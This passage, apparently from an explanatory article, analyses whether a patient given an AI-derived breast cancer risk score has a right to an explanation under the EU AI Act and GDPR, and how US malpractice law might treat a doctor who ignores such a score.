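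Ankolekar interprets the Act more broadly, as a legal basis for patients to ask about AI-driven medical recommendations, including those from medical device software. The wording of Article 86 supports the narrower view. If the invented patient lived in Vienna, Article 86 might entitle her to an explanation if an insurer used AI to price her health insurance, but it would not if a clinic used AI to estimate her risk of cancer.

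The right's start date is also unclear. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A week earlier, an amending law had postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The official text, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally applies already. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so an organization that received a request today could argue that no system legally has that status yet.

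The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that started selling a mammogram score to private clinics in 2027 could therefore keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it did not change the design significantly.

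### The credit-score ruling

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The most important such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court explained this phrase in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. A person in her position must be given an explanation that allows them to "understand and challenge the automated decision," according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it applied, so that she can tell which of her personal data it used and how. Telling her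 how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. The company therefore cannot refuse solely because the information is secret.

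If the ruling applied to a mammogram score, the invented patient could learn that the program had used four images from a particular date but not her family history. She could then object if the images belonged to someone else or came from an unsuitable machine, which would be a useful protection against clerical and technical errors.

The patient still would not learn why her risk was 3.4%. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, but nobody at this company knows the reason. A credit applicant can understand being told that a higher income would have led to approval, but the patient would learn nothing about her breast or what to do next from being told that her risk would have been 2.8% if several thousand pixels had been slightly darker.

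### When a doctor makes the final decision

The GDPR right generally covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but medical decisions usually involve a doctor. Ankolekar describes the paradox that human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, may therefore also weaken their claim to an explanation.

An earlier ruling loosens this limit. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, which also concerned credit scores, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises it. A company therefore cannot avoid the GDPR simply by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

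The invented patient could argue that her doctor drew strongly on the score, because there was no other reason to offer her an MRI. The clinic could answer that the doctor considered the evidence, discussed it with her and left the choice to her. It could add that offering an extra scan is not comparable to refusing a contract. The clinic probably has the better argument, though no court has ruled on this for a medical risk score.

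Her claim would be stronger if a screening program automatically gave women with low scores longer intervals between mammograms, because no doctor would have looked at her case and a wrong score could delay a diagnosis.

Article 86 of the AI Act, which sets out a right to explanation, doesn't help most patients, because it excludes the medical devices that their doctors use. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) suggests that the article could help people whom the GDPR leaves out, because it also covers decisions in which AI only advises a human. This applies to decisions about public benefits, for example.

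A patient whose doctor makes the final decision may therefore have no right under either law to an explanation of the score. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot point out that all EU countries protect her right to informed consent. However, that right does not oblige her doctor to give reasons for the score if nobody knows them.

### A doctor who ignores a high score

Suppose the invented patient's doctor sees the 3.4% and does nothing, and the patient is diagnosed with advanced breast cancer three years later. To win a malpractice case in the United States, she would generally have to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused her harm. A jury would often decide both questions.

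In an experiment published in 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues studied how potential jurors might judge such doctors. American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor more favorably for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

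In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues told participants about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

Both experiments suggest that a doctor takes a legal risk by ignoring a high score, especially now that a major guideline recommends considering an MRI. But neither matches the invented patient's case. The AI in Tobia's experiment recommended a treatment, and the AI in Bernstein's detected something already there, while the patient's score only gave a probability. Participants also read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case.

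The false-alarm result suggests a defense for the doctor. Once a woman has cancer, jurors may see her recorded score of 3.4% as a warning that came true. The doctor's lawyer could point out that many women with the same score stay healthy and never sue.

The doctor would be in a much better position after discussing the score with the patient. The guideline says to "consider" an MRI, so a doctor who explains the weak evidence for women her age, discusses the scan and records the patient's decision has followed it even if she declines. Never mentioning the score denies the patient that choice. The label's statement that the score should not be the sole basis for a decision supports using judgment, but it would be a poor excuse for not reading the result.

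She might still lose because she could not prove that the doctor's inaction harmed her. Courts usually ask whether better care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If an MRI would have helped only a quarter of future patients, as assumed earlier, that average would not be enough. She would need evidence about her own tumor, for example that its size at diagnosis meant an MRI would probably have found it a year earlier. Some states allow patients to claim for the loss of a chance of a better outcome, which would make her case easier.

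A doctor runs less legal risk by acting on a score that overstates a patient's risk than by missing a cancer. If an MRI leads to treatment for a harmless cancer, the patient cannot show that it was harmless. But when a doctor misses a cancer, the harm to the patient is obvious and the score is in her medical record. Fear of lawsuits may therefore push doctors to order more scans than the evidence justifies, even when the score is uncertain.

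No published court decision appears to concern a doctor's response to an image-based breast cancer score. The scores are new, and a lawsuit over a missed cancer could take years to reach a ruling. Following professional custom does not always protect a doctor, however. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington state held eye doctors liable for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, even though their profession didn't routinely test people her age. The court stressed that the test was cheap and harmless. Few other courts have followed that decision, and its reasoning fits breast MRI less well because the scan is neither cheap nor harmless. The reasoning would apply more easily to a doctor who had the score and didn't mention it, since telling the patient would have cost almost nothing.
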